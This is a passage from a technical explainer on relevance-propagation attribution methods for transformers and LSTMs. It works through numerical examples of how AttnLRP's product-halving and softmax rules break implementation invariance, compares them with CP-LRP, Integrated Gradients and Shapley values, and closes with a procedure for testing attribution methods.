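In the earlier example, a token has attention weights of ¼ and ¾ on two values, 8 and 4, so the terms are 2 and 3 and the output is 5. If the output has a relevance of 5, halving assigns 1 and 1.5 to the attention weights and the same amounts to the values. CP-LRP, the earlier variant that holds attention weights constant, assigns 2 and 3 to the values and nothing to the weights. In both variants, the assigned relevances sum to 5.

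In AttnLRP, the relevance of the attention weights continues through the softmax to the scores Z = QKᵀ/√d, where the same rule divides it between queries and keys:

R(Qⱼᵣ) = Σᵢ QⱼᵣKᵢᵣ / (2√d · Zⱼᵢ) · R(Zⱼᵢ)

R(Kᵢᵣ) = Σⱼ QⱼᵣKᵢᵣ / (2√d · Zⱼᵢ) · R(Zⱼᵢ)

These formulas differ from some earlier attempts by the factor of 2 in their denominators. According to Achtibat and colleagues, Ding and colleagues applied the ε-rule to attention in 2017 without this factor. This treats V as a fixed weight matrix when computing the relevance of A, and A as fixed when computing the relevance of V. Each calculation distributes the full relevance, so the total doubles. Chefer and colleagues proved this in 2021 and rescaled the results to restore the total. Achtibat and colleagues repeat the proof and show that halving makes the rescaling unnecessary.

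Some changes to the implementation don't affect the halved rule. For example, doubling the matrix that produces the queries and halving the one that produces the keys leaves every term QⱼᵣKᵢᵣ unchanged, so the shares don't change either. The implementation starts to affect the shares when a product has another product inside it.

### Three factors

You et al. prove that the rule violates implementation invariance by applying it to the two programs for x₁·x₂·x₃ at (2, 3, 4). Both start with a relevance of 24 at the output.

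In (x₁·x₂)·x₃, the last multiplication is 6·4, where 6 is x₁·x₂ and 4 is x₃. Each of these factors gets a score of 12. The score for x₁·x₂ then splits equally, so x₁ and x₂ get 6 each.

In x₁·(x₂·x₃), the last multiplication has the factors 2 and 12, which also get 12 each. This time x₁ keeps its 12, and x₂ and x₃ share the other 12.

| Calculation | x₁ | x₂ | x₃ |
|---|---|---|---|
| (x₁·x₂)·x₃ | 6 | 6 | 12 |
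| x₁·(x₂·x₃) | 12 | 6 | 6 |
| (x₁·x₃)·x₂ | 6 | 12 | 6 |
| x₁·x₂·x₃ as one operation | 8 | 8 | 8 |

The first two rows prove that the rule violates implementation invariance, and the proof does not depend on the numbers 2, 3 and 4. You et al. describe the rule as an ε-rule for bilinear layers, but the violation persists when ε is zero.

The last row follows from AttnLRP's rule for N factors, which applies to all three numbers only if the program multiplies them in a single operation. The rule treats the factors equally, so each gets a third of 24, or 8, as with IG and Shapley values. These scores are also the average of the three rows above. No sequence of two-factor multiplications gives the same result, because halving 24 repeatedly never produces 8.

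The pattern extends to any number of factors. A factor that lies inside d nested products has its relevance halved d times, so it gets

R = 2⁻ᵈ · y

where y is the value of the whole product. If a program multiplies eight numbers from left to right, the last gets 1/2 of the output and the first two get 1/128 each. If it multiplies them in pairs, then multiplies the pairs, and then the two results, every number lies inside three products and gets 1/8.

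In a network that mixes products with sums, Gradient × Input adds up one contribution for each path from an input to the output. When ε is zero and the only operations are products and linear layers, AttnLRP adds up the same contributions after multiplying each by 2⁻ᵈ, where d is now the number of products on the path. Rewriting the network in an equivalent form therefore leaves AttnLRP's attributions unchanged if the number of products on every path stays the same. For example, expanding x₁·(x₂ + x₃) into x₁·x₂ + x₁·x₃ doesn't change the attributions, because every path goes through one product in both forms.

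A bias can make the scores of equivalent networks differ even with only two factors. The function k·(x + 1) equals k·x + k, and at k = 2 and x = 3 both forms return 8. In the first form, k and the bracket get 4 each, and the bracket's 4 splits into 3 for x and 1 for the bias. In the second form, the term k·x has a relevance of 6, so k and x get 3 each. The remaining 2 goes to the term k, so k gets 5 in total. The scores for k and x are (4, 3) in the first network and (5, 3) in the second.

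The same problem can arise in standard attention. You et al. note that the softmax between the two matrix products prevents a program from reordering them, and say only that standard attention may also violate the axiom. But some transformers add a bias when they compute queries, so the score of a query against a key has the form (x + b)·k. A program could instead compute this score as x·k + b·k without changing the softmax. By the arithmetic above, this would change the relevance that reaches the key, provided that the softmax passes some relevance to the score.

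Gates can also make relevance depend on the order of multiplication. A Mamba block multiplies its main signal a by the gate SiLU(w), which is itself the product w·sigmoid(w). If the program computes SiLU as one operation, AttnLRP's rules give half the relevance to a and half to w. If it instead computes a·sigmoid(w) first and then multiplies by w, the rules give half to w and half to a·sigmoid(w). The second half splits into a quarter for a and a quarter for sigmoid(w), and the identity rule passes sigmoid(w)'s quarter on to w, so w ends up with three quarters. Rezaei Jafari and colleagues avoid this particular dependence by holding sigmoid(w) constant, which gives a and w half each in both programs.

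### Rules that give one factor everything

Holding a factor constant is older than halving. Researchers first needed an LRP rule for products in long short-term memory networks (LSTMs), which read a sequence one element at a time and store information in memory cells. At each step t, a cell computes

cₜ = fₜ·cₜ₋₁ + iₜ·zₜ

where zₜ is new information, and fₜ and iₜ are gates. A gate is a neuron with a value between 0 and 1 that controls how much of something passes through it. In each of these products, one factor is a gate and the other carries the signal. *Explaining Recurrent Neural Network Predictions in Sentiment Analysis* (2017) proposed giving the signal all of the relevance and the gate none. The reasoning was that the gate has already had its effect in the forward pass, where it decided how much of the signal to keep.

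The equal split followed in 2018, in work by Arjona-Medina and colleagues on reinforcement learning. Arras, Osman and colleagues (2019), in *Evaluating Recurrent Neural Network Explanations*, compared the two rules on a task with a known answer. They trained 50 LSTMs, each with a single memory cell, to add two numbers hidden in a longer sequence. A good explanation should give these two numbers scores that rise and fall with their values. When the signal received all the relevance, the correlation between score and value was above 0.99 for both numbers. With the equal split, it was 0.29 for the first number and 0.51 for the second. The two numbers together also received just over half of the relevance, ignoring signs.

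Arras and colleagues found a similar result on film reviews. They removed up to three words from each correctly classified sentence, starting with the most relevant, and measured the loss of accuracy. On their scale, removing words at random scores 0, and removing the words whose omission most lowers the predicted probability scores 100. The rule that gives all the relevance to the signal scored 97, while the equal split scored −3, no better than removing words at random.

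The depth formula may explain why halving did so badly. A number that entered the memory T steps ago has been multiplied by a forget gate fₜ at every step since. Each multiplication halves the relevance passed back, so after ten steps only 1/1024 of it remains on this path. The rest goes to the gates, which pass it on to the inputs that determined their values. This decay would also explain why the first number fared worse than the second. It occurs even if every forget gate equals 1, in which case a network without the gates would compute the same function.

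A rule that depends on the number of time steps in this way is hard to justify for an LSTM. The result doesn't apply directly to transformers, which multiply attention weights by values once per layer rather than once per token. But it does show that the distortion from halving depends on how deeply an architecture nests its products.

Deep Taylor Decomposition can support either rule. *Explaining and Interpreting LSTMs* (Arras, Arjona-Medina and colleagues, 2019) expands the product around the nearest point where it is zero. A sigmoid gate never reaches zero, so at that point the signal is zero and the gate keeps its value. Changing the gate there doesn't change the product, so the gate gets no relevance and the signal gets all of it. The decomposition is exact if the signal enters the product unchanged and approximate if it first passes through a tanh, as it does in a standard LSTM. The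 paper lists the equal split without such a derivation. Achtibat and colleagues later derived it by expanding around the actual input and removing the bias.

Rezaei Jafari and colleagues use both rules in one model. Mamba updates its state by

hₜ = Āₜ·hₜ₋₁ + B̄ₜ·xₜ

where Āₜ and B̄ₜ depend on the current input, much as an LSTM's gates do. They hold Āₜ and B̄ₜ constant, so all the relevance of the state goes to the previous state and the new input, and none of it decays by halves from step to step. At the gate that ends each block, they split equally. They considered holding one factor constant there too, but report that the equal split performed better, and they argue that it stays closer to the direction of the gradient.

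### Why no other split works

You et al. prove that splitting a product's relevance equally between its two factors violates implementation invariance. A short derivation extends the result to every other split that depends only on the two factors.

Suppose first that the left factor always gets a fixed share α and the right factor gets 1 − α, so that the rule conserves relevance. For the three-factor product, the shares are:

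| Calculation | x₁ | x₂ | x₃ |
|---|---|---|---|
| (x₁·x₂)·x₃ | α² | α(1 − α) | 1 − α |
| x₁·(x₂·x₃) | α | α(1 − α) | (1 − α)² |

The entries in the middle column always agree. Those in the first column agree only if α² = α, so α must be 0 or 1, and the last column gives the same condition. The result is therefore independent of the bracketing only if one side always receives all the relevance.

A program can also swap the factors without changing the product. The left factor of u·v is the right factor of v·u, so u gets a share α of the relevance in u·v and 1 − α in v·u. These shares are equal only if α = ½, which does not satisfy the earlier condition.

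The rules for LSTM gates avoid the second condition because they don't depend on the order of the factors. They assign all the relevance to the signal, so someone must first label one factor as the gate. CP-LRP similarly requires knowing which matrix holds the values. These labels come from the network's design. Nothing in the function u·v makes u the gate and v the signal, so two people who label the factors differently will get different scores for the same function.

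A rule can also let the shares vary with the values of the factors. Ding and colleagues proposed one such rule in 2017, which gives the factor u in a product uv a share of u/(u + v). With the factors 2 and 3, the first gets 2/5. If the network doubles the first factor before the multiplication and halves the result afterwards, the function is the same, but the factors are now 4 and 3, and the first gets 4/7.

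The same kind of rescaling also rules out every rule whose shares vary with the factors. Multiplying by a nonzero constant c, as in doubling or halving, is a linear operation with one input, so LRP passes all of the relevance through it. Implementation invariance therefore requires the share for c·u and v to equal the share for u and v, and likewise when c multiplies v. Two such rescalings can turn any pair of nonzero factors into any other, so the share must be the same for all such pairs, that is, fixed. The first part of the argument already rules out fixed shares.

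A rule could still avoid depending on the order of multiplication by using information from elsewhere in the network, such as how many factors each side already contains, or by giving up conservation. In the second case, let the left factor get a share α and the right factor a share β, with no requirement that they sum to 1. Independence of bracketing then requires α² = α and β² = β, and independence of factor order requires α = β. Either both shares are 0, which makes every score zero, or both are 1, which is the chain rule and gives the two factors a total of twice the product's relevance. Among rules that use only the two factors and pass on any relevance, the chain rule is therefore the only one that is independent of both bracketing and factor order.

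### Linear attention

Linear attention is the setting in which the order of multiplication is a practical choice, since the layer can compute QKᵀV in either order. Leaving out the constant scaling factor, its output is

Oⱼₚ = Σᵢ Σᵣ QⱼᵣKᵢᵣVᵢₚ

Each term is a product of a query entry, a key entry and a value entry, so the three-factor result applies to each term separately. In (QKᵀ)V, the value lies inside one product and the query and key lie inside two. In Q(KᵀV), the query lies inside one and the key and value lie inside two.

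IG treats all three factors alike. With a baseline of zero and no biases in the layers that produce the queries, keys and values, all three shrink in proportion as the input moves towards the baseline, so each gets a third of the term, just as x₁, x₂ and x₃ each got a third of their product. The shares of each term are therefore:

| Calculation | Query | Key | Value |
|---|---|---|---|
| AttnLRP on (QKᵀ)V | ¼ | ¼ | ½ |
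| AttnLRP on Q(KᵀV) | ½ | ¼ | ¼ |
| IG, zero baseline | ⅓ | ⅓ | ⅓ |

Users usually want scores for tokens rather than for queries, keys and values. In each term, the key and value come from the token being attended to, and the query comes from the token that attends to it. So (QKᵀ)V assigns three quarters of the term to the attended token, Q(KᵀV) assigns it half, and IG assigns it two thirds.

Consider two tokens represented by the single numbers 1 and 2, and let each token's query, key and value all equal that number. The output for the second token is

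2·1·1 + 2·2·2 = 2 + 8 = 10

In (QKᵀ)V, the layer first computes the second token's attention scores, 2·1 = 2 and 2·2 = 4, and then multiplies them by the values 1 and 2. The two terms have relevances of 2 and 8. Half of each goes to the values, so v₁ gets 1 and v₂ gets 4. The other halves go to the attention scores and split again. The score for the first token passes 0.5 to q₂ and 0.5 to k₁, and the score for the second passes 2 to q₂ and 2 to k₂. The first token gets a total of 1 + 0.5 = 1.5 from v₁ and k₁, and the second gets 4 + 2.5 + 2 = 8.5 from v₂, q₂ and k₂.

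In Q(KᵀV), the layer first computes 1·1 + 2·2 = 5 and then multiplies it by the query, 2, to get 10. The query gets half of the 10 units of relevance. The other 5 divide between the two terms of the sum in the ratio 1 to 4, and each term's share splits equally between its key and value. The first token gets 0.5 + 0.5 = 1, and the second gets 5 + 2 + 2 = 9.

As a function of the two tokens, the output is x₂·(x₁² + x₂²), from which the scores of the methods that satisfy the axiom follow directly:

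| Method | First token | Second token | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|
| AttnLRP on (QKᵀ)V | 1.5 | 8.5 | 10 |
| AttnLRP on Q(KᵀV) | 1 | 9 | 10 |
| IG, zero baseline | 1.33 | 8.67 | 10 |
| Shapley values, zero baseline | 1 | 9 | 10 |
| LOO | 2 | 10 | 12 |
| Gradient × Input | 4 | 26 | 30 |

Q(KᵀV) matches the Shapley values because both divide every term in the same way. A term that involves two different tokens is zero unless both are present, so the Shapley value gives each token half of it. A term that involves only one token goes entirely to that token. For one layer of linear attention without biases, only this order of multiplication therefore returns exact Shapley values for tokens. However, AttnLRP doesn't specify this order, and the match generally fails when several layers follow one another.

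The differences in this example are small, but they can change which token gets the most relevance. Suppose that the second token's query is 1, both keys are 1, and the values are 8 and 2. The output is again 10, with a term of 8 for the first token and 2 for the second. Under (QKᵀ)V, the first token gets ¾·8 = 6 and the second gets 4. Under Q(KᵀV), the first gets ½·8 = 4 and the second gets 6.

Longer texts widen the gap for the reading token. If a token reads 100 tokens, itself included, and each contributes 1 to an output of 100, its own score is 25.75 under (QKᵀ)V and 50.5 under Q(KᵀV). Each of the other 99 tokens gets 0.75 in the first case and 0.5 in the second. Changing the order scales all of these other tokens' scores by the same number, so their ranking among themselves stays the same. In a single layer, then, the violation only affects how credit is split between the reading token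 and the tokens it reads. With more layers, the effects mix, because a token that reads in one layer is read in the next. You et al. also found that the two orders gave correlated but unequal scores in a small network trained on images of handwritten digits.

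## Softmax: how the result depends on which operations the rule sees

The softmax in ordinary attention fixes the order of the two matrix products, but a program can compute the softmax itself in different ways, for example as a single operation or as exponentials, a sum and a division. AttnLRP's rules cover both versions and give different scores for each.

### AttnLRP's rule for softmax

The numbers z₁ to zₙ that enter a softmax are its logits. The weights that come out are

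sⱼ = exp(zⱼ) / Σₖ exp(zₖ)

Achtibat and colleagues derive a rule for this operation through Deep Taylor Decomposition, with the actual input as the reference point. They need the derivative of each weight with respect to each logit. Raising a logit raises its own weight and lowers all the others:

∂sᵢ/∂zᵢ = sᵢ(1 − sᵢ)

∂sⱼ/∂zᵢ = −sⱼsᵢ for j ≠ i

The contribution of zᵢ to sⱼ is zᵢ times this derivative. Let R′ⱼ be the relevance that has arrived at sⱼ. Multiplying the contribution by R′ⱼ/sⱼ gives zᵢ(1 − sᵢ)R′ᵢ from the logit's own weight and −zᵢsᵢR′ⱼ from each of the others. These add up to

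Rᵢ = zᵢ · (R′ᵢ − sᵢ Σⱼ R′ⱼ)

To compare this with the gradient, divide by zᵢ and write each R′ⱼ as sⱼ times its multiplier:

m(zᵢ) = sᵢ · (m(sᵢ) − Σⱼ sⱼ m(sⱼ))

The chain rule gives the same formula. The sum on the right is the weighted average of the multipliers, so a logit has a positive multiplier if its weight's multiplier is above that average.

As an example, take f = 4s₁ + s₂ with logits (2, 1). This is what an attention layer computes when it reads two tokens whose values are fixed at 4 and 1. The weights are 0.731 and 0.269, the output is 3.193, and the relevances that arrive at the weights are 2.924 and 0.269. The rule then gives

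R₁ = 2 · (2.924 − 0.731 · 3.193) = 1.18

R₂ = 1 · (0.269 − 0.269 · 3.193) = −0.59

The second score is negative because raising the second logit moves weight from the value 4 to the value 1.

### The hidden bias

The two scores sum to 0.59, although the softmax received a relevance of 3.19. The constant term of the linear approximation, a hidden bias, absorbs the other 2.60. Achtibat and colleagues allow this because softmax returns positive weights even when every logit is zero.

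The example supports their reasoning. With both logits at zero, f is 2.5, so the logits can account for only 0.69 of the 3.19 output. IG with a baseline of zero distributes exactly this 0.69, and AttnLRP's rule comes close with 0.59.

However, the rule does not conserve relevance among the logits. You et al. describe AttnLRP's product and softmax rules as conserving relevance locally, and Sarpong and Commey write that LRP satisfies conservation by construction. For softmax, both statements hold only if the total includes the hidden bias. If all the logits are zero, the bias absorbs all the incoming relevance.

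The loss can be large in a full attention layer. In the earlier example, a token reads the values 8 and 4 with weights of ¼ and ¾, from logits of 0 and ln 3, and the output is 5. Halving assigns 2.5 to the values and 2.5 to the weights. The first logit is zero, so it gets no relevance. The second gets

ln 3 · (1.5 − ¾ · 2.5) = −0.41

The values, queries and keys together receive 2.09 of the 5 units of relevance that entered the layer, and the hidden bias absorbs the remaining 2.91.

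### Softmax as a series of simpler operations

The rule follows the chain rule, so it can't cause a violation of implementation invariance by itself. The dependence appears when a network computes the same softmax from simpler operations, for which AttnLRP also has rules. The comparison below is a derivation from those published rules, not an experiment. For the two logits, the operations are

e₁ = exp(z₁), e₂ = exp(z₂)

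S = e₁ + e₂

r = 1/S

s₁ = e₁·r, s₂ = e₂·r

Working backwards from the relevances of 2.924 and 0.269 at the weights:

- The two products split their relevance equally. So e₁ gets 1.46, e₂ gets 0.13, and r gets the same amounts again, 1.60 in total.
- The reciprocal has a single input, so the identity rule passes 1.60 to S.
- The ε-rule divides the relevance of S in proportion to the exponentials, which gives 1.17 to e₁ and 0.43 to e₂.
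- Each exponential has a single input, so z₁ gets 1.46 + 1.17 = 2.63 and z₂ gets 0.13 + 0.43 = 0.56.

The scores are now (2.63, 0.56) instead of (1.18, −0.59). The second logit's score has changed sign, although the function is the same. LOO, setting each logit to zero in turn, gives (1.39, −0.45), where the second score is negative, as it is under the single-operation rule.

For any number of logits, the same steps give

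Rᵢ = ½ · (R′ᵢ + sᵢ Σⱼ R′ⱼ)

This differs from the single-operation rule in two ways: the factor in front is ½ instead of zᵢ, and the minus sign has become a plus. Each difference comes from a particular operation:

| Operation | Chain rule multiplies relevance by | AttnLRP multiplies relevance by |
|---|---|---|
| Product, for each factor | 1 | ½ |
| Reciprocal | −1 | 1 |
| Sum | each term's share | each term's share |
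| Exponential | z | 1 |

The sign changes because of the reciprocal. A larger sum S makes every weight smaller, so the chain rule passes relevance back through the reciprocal with a minus sign, which the identity rule drops. If all the relevances arriving at the weights are positive, the series of operations therefore can't give any logit a negative score, even when raising that logit would lower the output.

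AttnLRP's identity rule was arguably meant for activation functions such as ReLU and GELU, not for exponentials and reciprocals. Achtibat and colleagues warn that the rule can be unstable for functions that aren't zero at zero, and the exponential is one of these. If we instead treat the exponential and the reciprocal as they treat softmax, with a linear approximation whose bias absorbs relevance, both operations follow the chain rule and only the halving of products departs from it. The scores become (0.59, −0.29), which have the right signs but are exactly half of those for the single operation, so they still depend on the implementation.

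There are other ways to write the same function. For two logits, s₁ equals sigmoid(z₁ − z₂), so f can also be computed as

f = 1 + 3·sigmoid(z₁ − z₂)

Here the constant 1 absorbs 1 unit of relevance, and the sigmoid passes the remaining 2.19 to the difference z₁ − z₂, which equals 1. The logits z₁ and z₂ contribute 2 and −1 to this difference, so they receive 4.39 and −2.19 units of relevance.

| Calculation | z₁ | z₂ | Absorbed by biases |
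|---|---|---|---|
| AttnLRP, softmax as one operation | 1.18 | −0.59 | 2.60 |
| AttnLRP, series of operations | 2.63 | 0.56 | 0 |
| AttnLRP, sigmoid of the difference | 4.39 | −2.19 | 1 |
| LOO | 1.39 | −0.45 | – |
| IG, zero baseline | 1.39 | −0.69 | – |
| Shapley values, zero baseline | 1.26 | −0.57 | – |

Of the three AttnLRP results, the one that treats softmax as a single operation is closest to those of each of the other three methods. So there are good reasons to treat softmax as one operation, but they come from the function's behaviour. The rules alone don't require a network to be written that way.

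### What the software counts as one operation

Developers of attribution software have to decide what counts as an operation. As Lee and Millan Arias (2025) describe in *Always Keep Your Promises*, existing LRP libraries mostly attach rules to modules, the building blocks of a network's code, such as a linear layer or a whole attention layer. AttnLRP's own library needs a modified copy of each model it supports. Lee and Millan Arias instead apply rules to the individual operations that deep-learning software records to compute gradients. Their rules for 47 types of operation covered 31,440 of the 31,465 operations recorded in 15 models, including language, image and audio models.

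Their tool uses AttnLRP's rule for softmax as one operation. They also note that a tool can break a fused operation, which combines several steps, into parts that already have rules. This would be only a convenience for gradients, but it can change LRP scores, as the example shows. The list of operations that a tool leaves whole is therefore part of the method's definition.

Lee and Millan Arias state that every operation conserves relevance, so the relevance of its inputs equals that of its outputs. The softmax rule they reproduce satisfies this only if the hidden bias again counts as an input. They also suggest a different rule for additions, which divides relevance in proportion to the absolute values of the terms. This doesn't change the result for the series of operations above, because exponentials are always positive, but in the sigmoid version it would give the logits relevances of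 1.46 and 0.73 instead of 4.39 and −2.19.

### Adding the same number to every logit

Some ways of rewriting a softmax leave the scores unchanged. Adding the same number to all the logits doesn't change the weights, because softmax depends only on the differences between logits. If the inputs are x₁ = 2 and x₂ = 1, and a layer beneath the softmax adds 10 to each, the logits become 12 and 11. The multipliers are still 0.59 and −0.59, so the relevances of the logits grow to 12 · 0.59 = 7.08 and 11 · (−0.59) = −6.49.

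The ε-rule then passes relevance from the logits to the inputs, and the biases absorb their share. x₁ gets 2/12 of 7.08, which is 1.18, and x₂ gets 1/11 of −6.49, which is −0.59. These input scores are the same as before the shift, although the relevance of the logits has changed.

The same argument covers a bias in the keys. If a transformer adds a vector b to every key, all the logits for a given query q change by the same amount, q·b times the scaling factor. The multipliers of the logits in one row always sum to zero, so the bias adds nothing to the query's score. The ε-rule also removes the bias's effect on the keys' scores. AttnLRP therefore gives the same attributions with and without the key bias, despite its halving rule.

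Programs routinely subtract the largest logit from all the logits to keep the exponentials from overflowing. The largest shifted logit is then exactly 0, and so is its relevance. Software cannot recover the multiplier by dividing this relevance by the shifted logit, so it should pass the multiplier itself back through the subtraction.

Other softmax rules redistribute the hidden bias to restore conservation. According to Achtibat and colleagues, Voita and colleagues (2021) split it equally among the logits. Chefer and colleagues used the identity rule, which gives each logit the relevance of its own weight, and Ding and colleagues probably did too, although they don't discuss softmax explicitly. For vision transformers, Achtibat and colleagues suggest a version of the z⁺-rule that lets a positive hidden bias absorb relevance but doesn't follow the chain rule.

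Applying each rule to the example gives these scores for x₁ and x₂:

| Softmax rule | No shift | 10 added to both logits |
|---|---|---|
| AttnLRP | 1.18, −0.59 | 1.18, −0.59 |
| Hidden bias split equally | 2.48, 0.71 | 1.40, −0.47 |
| Identity rule | 2.92, 0.27 | 0.49, 0.02 |
| z⁺-rule | 1.24, 0.08 | 0.40, 0.02 |
| Series of operations | 2.63, 0.56 | 0.44, 0.05 |

Under AttnLRP's rule, the relevance of a logit is the logit times a number that depends only on the weights and their relevance. When the next layer divides by the logit, the logit cancels. A share of the hidden bias isn't proportional to the logit, so it doesn't cancel, and the result depends on the absolute size of the logits even though that size doesn't affect the output.

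The protection also depends on the linear layer below. If the ε-rule leaves biases out of its denominators, x₁ and x₂ receive all the relevance of their logits. AttnLRP's softmax rule then gives them 7.08 and −6.49 after the shift, while the identity rule gives 2.92 and 0.27 before and after it. Splitting the hidden bias equally fails whether or not the denominators include biases.

Redistribution can also make the scores extremely large. Suppose a logit is zero because its two contributions, 3 and −3, cancel. AttnLRP's rule gives it a relevance of zero. If a redistributing rule gives it a relevance of 1 instead, the next layer divides 3 and −3 by a tiny ε, because their sum is zero. If ε is one millionth, the scores are 3 million and −3 million. Achtibat and colleagues show this effect in the language model LLaMA 2-7b, on a question about how high climbers got on Mount Everest in 1922. The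 relevances lie between −4 and 4 under AttnLRP and CP-LRP, but reach about ±10¹⁵ when the softmax rule splits the hidden bias equally or uses the identity rule.

A third way to enforce conservation is to leave the hidden bias out of the calculation. The shift then doesn't change the result, but Achtibat and colleagues warn that this method can reverse the signs of attributions. In the example, raising z₁ lowers s₂, yet z₁ gets a positive share of s₂'s relevance.

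### The products on either side of the softmax

Even if every program treats softmax as one operation, AttnLRP violates implementation invariance in standard attention when a transformer adds a bias to its queries. AttnLRP's softmax rule passes relevance to the logits, so rewriting (x + b)·k as x·k + b·k changes the keys' scores.

Suppose the reading token's query is x + 1, where x is computed from the input and equals 1, and the added 1 is a bias. The keys are 1 and 0.5, so the logits are again 2 and 1, and the output is f = 4s₁ + s₂. One program multiplies the complete query by each key. The logits have relevances of 1.18 and −0.59, and the rule assigns half of each to the corresponding key, so the keys get 0.59 and −0.29.

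An equivalent program computes each logit as x·k + k. For the first key, both terms equal 1, so each gets half of the logit's relevance, or 0.59. The product x·k passes half of its share to the key, and the term k passes on all of its share, so the key gets 0.29 + 0.59 = 0.88. The same calculation gives the second key −0.44. The query's input x gets 0.15 in both programs.

The two programs compute the same logits, weights and output, but their scores for the keys are (0.59, −0.29) and (0.88, −0.44). If the values 4 and 1 also depend on the input, the product of weights and values halves all of these scores, but they still differ between the programs.

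### Holding the attention weights constant

CP-LRP avoids the question of how to propagate relevance through softmax by not doing so. Ali, Schnake and colleagues (2022), in *XAI for Transformers*, arrived at it by examining where Gradient × Input fails to conserve relevance. For an attention layer with suitably centred inputs, they prove that

relevance of the inputs = relevance of the outputs + 2 · C

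where C depends on the covariance between the logits and the vectors being averaged, weighted by the attention weights. The factor of 2 is the usual doubling at a product, here of a query and a key. The covariance is rarely zero, because the logits are themselves computed from those vectors.

Their remedy is to treat the attention weights as constants once the network has produced its output. The layer is then an ordinary linear layer with the weights A, and the ε-rule with ε at zero gives

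R(Vᵢₚ) = Σⱼ AⱼᵢVᵢₚ / Oⱼₚ · R(Oⱼₚ)

As with the halving rule, the scores can be computed by applying ordinary Gradient × Input to a modified network, in this case one that treats the attention weights and the normalisation layers' divisors as constants. Ali and colleagues tested conservation on a film-review classifier and on a model that recognises handwritten digits. Their method's scores summed to nearly the output, and they attribute the small gaps to biases in linear layers. When they applied Gradient × Input to the unmodified digit model, the sums were almost anticorrelated with the outputs.

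The layer with values 8 and 4 shows how differently the three methods divide an output of 5:

| Method | Values | Queries and keys | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient × Input | 5 | −1.65 | 3.35 |
| AttnLRP | 2.5 | −0.41 | 2.09 |
| CP-LRP | 5 | 0 | 5 |

CP-LRP is the only one of the three that conserves relevance here. It also gives the same scores whether a program computes softmax as one operation or as several, because no relevance enters the softmax.

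However, CP-LRP can't explain why the token attended where it did. Reversing the sign of the query in this layer would swap the two weights and raise the output from 5 to 7, yet the query gets a score of zero. Ali and colleagues note that the sequence supplying the queries becomes disconnected. This matters most when the queries come from a different text than the values, as when a translation model attends to the source sentence. A token may still get relevance through its value or through connections that bypass the attention layer. Achtibat and colleagues object that ignoring queries and keys makes the scores less faithful and prevents analysis of the neurons that compute the queries and keys.

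Giving all the relevance to the value also makes the result independent of bracketing. In (QKᵀ)V, the value gets everything because QKᵀ is held constant. In Q(KᵀV), holding first Q and then K constant gives the same result. But, as with LSTM gates, the scores still depend on which factor we call the value. In the earlier linear attention example, where the second token's output is 10, CP-LRP gives the first token 2 and the second token 8. If we instead treat the second token's query as the value and the sum of key–value products as its weight, the second token gets all 10.

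In softmax attention the choice is less arbitrary, since only one factor of AV consists of positive weights that sum to 1. It is reasonable to interpret these weights as selecting content, but the user adds this interpretation to the function.

### Two suspected sources of error

You et al. suspect that propagating relevance through softmax makes LRP less accurate, meaning that it agrees less with LOO. They propose two reasons and cite a comparison on the language model BERT in which CP-LRP agreed with LOO better than AttnLRP did.

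They call the first reason structural bias. When all logits are equal, softmax returns equal weights, which reflect a default behaviour rather than evidence in the input. According to You and colleagues, LRP then spreads relevance evenly over the inputs, even when all features are close to zero and LOO would give them almost none. This description applies more to rules that redistribute the hidden bias than to AttnLRP. For f = 4s₁ + s₂ with both logits at zero, the identity rule gives scores of 2 and 0.5. AttnLRP's rule gives zero to both, as LOO does, because the hidden bias absorbs the default output.

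The second reason, linearisation error, does apply to AttnLRP. Its softmax rule uses the slope at the actual logits, whereas LOO measures the effect of removing an input. You et al. expect the error to be serious when the logits are large but similar, because the weights are then nearly equal even though single inputs can strongly affect the output. With logits of (5, 5), the rule gives scores of 3.75 and −3.75, while setting each logit to zero in turn gives LOO scores of 1.48 and −1.48. In this example the slope gives the right signs and overstates the effects by a factor of about 2.5, although You et al. argue that it carries little information in such cases.

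When one weight is close to 1, the slope is nearly zero and barely reflects the effect of removing a logit. With logits of (10, 0), the rule gives the first logit a score of 0.001, but setting that logit to zero lowers the output by 1.5. For a softmax at the end of a classifier, Achtibat and colleagues suggest dividing the logits by a larger constant to flatten the weights. In their experiments, they removed the final softmax and started from the logits. They argue that the problem is less serious inside an attention layer because the values still receive their half of the relevance.

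Neither reason concerns implementation invariance. Gradient × Input has the same linearisation error at a softmax but still satisfies the axiom, because the error is the same for every functionally equivalent network. You et al. prove a violation only for products, and their only evidence on softmax is measured agreement with LOO.

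## How to test an attribution method for implementation invariance

Implementation invariance can be tested directly by applying the method to two networks that compute the same function and comparing the attributions. Agreement with leave-one-out (LOO) can't settle whether a method satisfies it.

### The procedure

1. Choose a rewrite of the network and prove by algebra that it preserves the output for every input.
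2. Build the rewritten network from the original's weights, without any further training.
3. Run both networks on the same inputs and confirm that their outputs and gradients agree up to rounding error.
4. Compute attributions for both networks with the same settings.
5. Compare the two scores of each input feature.
6. Repeat steps 4 and 5 with a control method that satisfies the axiom, such as IG or Gradient × Input.

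The algebra in step 1 establishes that the networks are functionally equivalent, and step 3 catches mistakes in applying it. For example, adding a constant vector b to every key doesn't change the output of softmax attention, but in linear attention it adds q·b times the sum of the values to the output for a query q, so the outputs in step 3 would differ. Comparing gradients makes the check stricter, because two different functions can have the same output at one input but different gradients there.

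Sarpong and Commey describe research showing that different attention weights can produce identical or nearly identical predictions. Swapping these weights doesn't test implementation invariance, because the two models may still differ on other inputs.

The rewritten network must also take the same inputs as the original. Suppose we add a constant to every pixel and adjust the first layer's biases to compensate. The predictions stay the same, but the new network computes a different function because it takes shifted images as input. According to *A Survey on Explainable Artificial Intelligence (XAI)* (2019), such a shift leaves gradients unchanged but can change IG scores. If the baseline is all zeros in both cases, IG compares the image with a different reference after the shift, so the change in scores doesn't violate implementation invariance.

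"The same settings" in step 4 means everything about the explanation that isn't part of the model. For ordinary IG, the settings are the baseline and the number of steps. For LRP, they are the value of ε, the treatment of biases and the rule for each type of operation. *Causal Integrated Gradients* (2026) uses a version of IG whose path follows assumed causal relations between features, and those assumptions are settings too. Changing them is supposed to change the scores, so the paper's invariance proof holds them fixed and varies only the model.

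Keeping LRP's rules the same takes some care because the rewritten network may contain different operations. In the example on the Python Package Index (PyPI) page for AttnLRP's library, the user attaches the ε-rule to every linear layer and the identity rule to every RMSNorm layer. If a rewrite replaces one of these layers with plain operations that have no rule, the software may use ordinary gradients there. The scores would then differ because of the missing rule, so the difference would reveal little about the published method. It's best to assign a rule to every type of operation before the test and check that the software applies it.

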